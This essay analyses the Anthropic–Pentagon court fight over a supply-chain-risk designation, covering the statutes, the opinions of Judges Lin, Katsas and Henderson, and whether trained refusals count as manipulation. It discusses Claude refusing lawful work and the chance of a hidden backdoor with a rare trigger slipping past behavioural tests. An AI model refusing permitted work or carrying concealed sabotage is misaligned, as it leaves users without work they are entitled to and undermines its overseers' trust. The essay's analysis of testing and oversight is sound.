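| The Pentagon's tests would catch sabotage | Anthropic | A trial in which a separate team plants flaws for the testers to find |
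| Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons | Anthropic | Failure rates under realistic conditions, and an agreed limit to compare them with |

The claim about degradation is the easiest to check. If the hashes match, Anthropic hasn't changed the model. Claude could still do worse over time if an enemy changed its vehicles or tactics, but so could any supplier's model.

Trained refusals are also fairly easy to measure if they are common. Suppose the Pentagon puts 10,000 routine requests to each version, and the old one refuses 200 while the new one refuses 300. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so officials could reject the new version or ask Anthropic to fix it. They would be less likely to notice a refusal that appears only in rare battlefield situations.

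Katsas and Lin seem to disagree about whether Anthropic can enforce its usage policy. Lin calls the policy a purely contractual limit that the company can't enforce technologically, while Katsas thinks it can do so through training. Both could be right, because Anthropic can't add a refusal to a model already in service but could train one into the next version. Testing Claude Gov on lawful tasks close to the two prohibitions would show whether Anthropic had already trained in such refusals, but neither side appears to have published such a test.

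The Pentagon's best technical argument is that a supplier could hide sabotage in its model. Anthropic pointed to tests in which officials give Claude prompts that imitate its real work and compare the answers with those of earlier models and humans. Such tests could easily miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. But the government gave Judge Lin no evidence for this argument, and it didn't claim that its own audit of the Anthropic technology it already used had found tampering.

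The argument also applies to every supplier of a large trained model. Government lawyers conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so their case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether the company could be trusted.

A public quarrel over terms is poor evidence that a company is planning covert sabotage. A saboteur would do better to accept the Pentagon's terms, keep its clearance and deliver a corrupted model later. The government itself said that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed, so signing on February 27 would not have removed the risk. A military is entitled to consider that a supplier could turn hostile after losing a dispute, but Lin found no articulable basis for thinking that Anthropic would.

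The Pentagon's conduct doesn't suggest much fear of sabotage either. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, and the war with Iran began the next day with Claude in use. The Pentagon may have thought removing it abruptly was even riskier. But on March 4, a day after the designation, Michael sent Anthropic new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

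### Why the two courts disagreed

The courts were applying different statutes, but they also read the same events differently.

| | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by | Judge Lin | Judges Katsas and Rao, with Judge Henderson dissenting |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Last verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
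| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Milder measures | No sign that Hegseth considered them | Hegseth could choose a "clean break" |

Under § 3252, a supply-chain risk is the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Judge Lin held that Congress had covert acts and hacks in mind, and that openly insisting on contract terms doesn't qualify. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth told six congressional committees that milder measures weren't available, but didn't say which ones he had considered.

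Beyond the statutory question, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and had punished it without first giving it a chance to respond. Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from dealing with Anthropic, as his own lawyers conceded. The ruling doesn't force the Pentagon to use Claude, and the Pentagon can still choose another supplier by ordinary means.

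The other law, § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that anyone, adversary or not, could sabotage a product, maliciously add functions the buyer doesn't want, take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. According to the National Law Review, Katsas held that Anthropic manipulated Claude's design and operation when it trained the model not to perform certain tasks. In his reading, the law is concerned with how a supplier changes a product's function, whatever its reasons. He accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive, but only the statute she applied required one.

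For example, a company might sell a translation program that it has trained to refuse to translate torture manuals, and say so in its brochure. Lin would probably not call this subversion, since the company is not an adversary and is not hiding anything. Under Katsas's reading, the training could count as manipulation, and the defense secretary could exclude the company if he made the other findings the law requires.

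The judges also drew opposite conclusions from the two sides' continued talks. Lin took Michael's March 4 e-mail as a sign that the supposed security threat was a pretext. Katsas took the Pentagon's pursuit of the relationship, even after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI, as evidence that the company's speech wasn't the problem. The evidence fits both interpretations better than either judge acknowledges, because an official could want Claude, dislike the restrictions and resent the publicity at once.

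The appeals judges had leaned towards the government from the start. When they declined to suspend the designation in April, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, MeriTalk reported. At the May hearing, Judge Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

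#### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought "otherwise manipulate" should take its meaning from the words before it. Since the list starts with sabotage and malicious additions, she would limit the final phrase to deceptive or intentionally subversive acts. This is a strong textual argument, because if any deliberate change to a product's function counted as manipulation, Congress would have had little reason to specify that someone must introduce an unwanted function "maliciously".

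Katsas answered that the statute uses "manipulate" in two places and that the word doesn't always imply bad intent. He is also right that a defence system that fails to fire is equally dangerous whether or not its designer meant well. But a buyer that dislikes a well-meant feature can usually buy something else. Henderson warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

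The National Law Review article gives examples of how broadly the majority's reading could apply. A company that can cut off a customer for nonpayment could be a supply-chain risk, because it could deny the government access. So could a developer that sends out software updates. A later secretary might never use the power this way, but companies would have to rely on his restraint.

The Pentagon's best reply is that cancelling its own contract with Anthropic wouldn't have removed Claude from other contractors' products. Government lawyers argued this before Lin, who answered that Michael hadn't mentioned it in his memo and that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with risky subcontractors. Katsas was more sympathetic and accepted that Hegseth could avoid a slow and uncertain review of every system that used Claude.

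On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the court will do only if a majority of its active judges agree. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing on November 16. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling against the broader measures still stands.

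### Open restrictions and concealed ones

Anthropic did not conceal its two restrictions, so they don't fit the definition of a malicious guardrail, which requires concealment. Concealment matters practically as well as legally. A military that doesn't know about a restriction can't plan around it by refusing the product, buying a second system or keeping the first one away from tasks it might decline, and it may discover the restriction in battle.

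A supplier can announce a restriction without anyone knowing exactly what it will block. If the restriction is a contract clause that forbids autonomous weapons, both sides can read it and argue about its meaning. If it is a refusal trained into a model's weights, the supplier can disclose it only in outline. Anthropic could publish the rule it was trying to teach and still be surprised when the model refused to help plan a minefield. The CDC seems to have had this kind of problem, although no one had deceived it.

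So the Pentagon had a legitimate complaint about trained refusals even if Anthropic acted in good faith. It needed a measurement of how often Claude Gov refused lawful work. Treating an honest but unpredictable refusal as sabotage confuses two problems with different remedies. Further training may fix the refusal, but it won't establish whether the buyer should trust the supplier's next model.

Under the appeals court's reading of § 4713, it matters less legally whether a supplier discloses its restrictions. The law could cover both a supplier that announces it has trained a model to refuse and one that hides this, though officials may treat the two differently. It is less clear whether the law would cover a restriction that exists only in a contract. Katsas relied on the training, while Henderson feared that the ruling would cover anyone who enforced restrictions the government disliked.

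### Who should set the limits?

The government's strongest argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off money, but neither can remove Amodei. If a company supplies software that the military can't easily replace, its terms of service can work like a national policy that nobody elected it to make. Anthropic's views might be sensible in this case, but another company could use the same power to stop the military from defending an ally the company disliked.

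Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed a brief for the government in Washington. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This concern applies even if no one intends sabotage, because a commander who isn't sure whether a tool will work, or whether using it breaks a contract, may hesitate or plan badly.

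Anthropic's strongest argument is that a supplier has to be able to say what its product can't do. A helicopter maker can set a maximum load without claiming command of the air force. Amodei similarly presented the restrictions as coming from the company's knowledge of how its models fail. Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's charge that the company wanted a veto over military operations.

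The helicopter comparison fits the restriction on autonomous weapons much better than the one on surveillance. Anthropic could lift the weapons restriction once tests showed that Claude was reliable enough. But the company worries partly that AI makes mass surveillance too easy, so a more capable Claude would only make the surveillance restriction more important to it. That is a political judgment that citizens may share, particularly as mass surveillance could make it harder to hold a government to account, but Congress has a better claim than a company to decide the matter.

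A supplier's power over a buyer depends largely on whether the buyer can switch to another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. If so, Anthropic's terms restrained only those who chose to use Claude, and the Pentagon could end the problem by switching. But Michael has admitted that the department depended on a single AI supplier. In that case the democratic argument is stronger, though this dependence also suggests that the Pentagon should have bought a second system earlier.

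At most, the democratic argument supports the government's right to reject Anthropic's terms, a right Lin never questioned. It doesn't explain why agencies with no military role had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor's unrelated business with Anthropic endangered anyone. The argument for excluding Claude from weapons systems is much stronger than the argument for the wider bans.

### Would either outcome make guardrails easier to check?

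If the Pentagon gets the terms it wants, suppliers will set no usage restrictions beyond the law. Testers would then have fewer refusals to look for, and commanders would run into fewer unexpected ones. But the Pentagon could change most of the remaining limits itself. If it excludes a supplier, it would also need to search the replacement models for backdoors in the same way, and it hasn't said what evidence would have been enough to clear Anthropic.

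If Anthropic won completely, its two public prohibitions would stand, but compliance would still be hard to verify because the company can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do. That lack of access made it less plausible that Anthropic could sabotage the model, but it also left the company with little ability to enforce its prohibitions. If an agency used Claude for mass surveillance on a classified network, Anthropic would probably learn of it only from a whistleblower or a journalist.

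More access would help Anthropic check compliance, but it would revive the Pentagon's original fear. A company that could read prompts might learn military secrets, and one that could block them would have the switch that Michael worried about. If an inspector general held the logs, the supplier could ask for an investigation without seeing the operations, which would avoid some of these problems.

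The lawsuit has so far revealed more about Claude Gov than anyone would have to publish if either side got the outcome it wants. Outsiders now know from sworn evidence that its monitor can't block a request and that Anthropic can't see the risk scores. They still don't know which lawful requests the model refuses, or how it performed in the Pentagon's tests.

A contract could require the supplier to list the refusals it has tried to train into each version, and require the buyer to measure them before deployment. This would have answered part of the Pentagon's complaint without removing either prohibition. But after the appeals court's ruling, a supplier's lawyers may advise it to write down as little as possible, because such a list could be used as evidence that it had manipulated its product.
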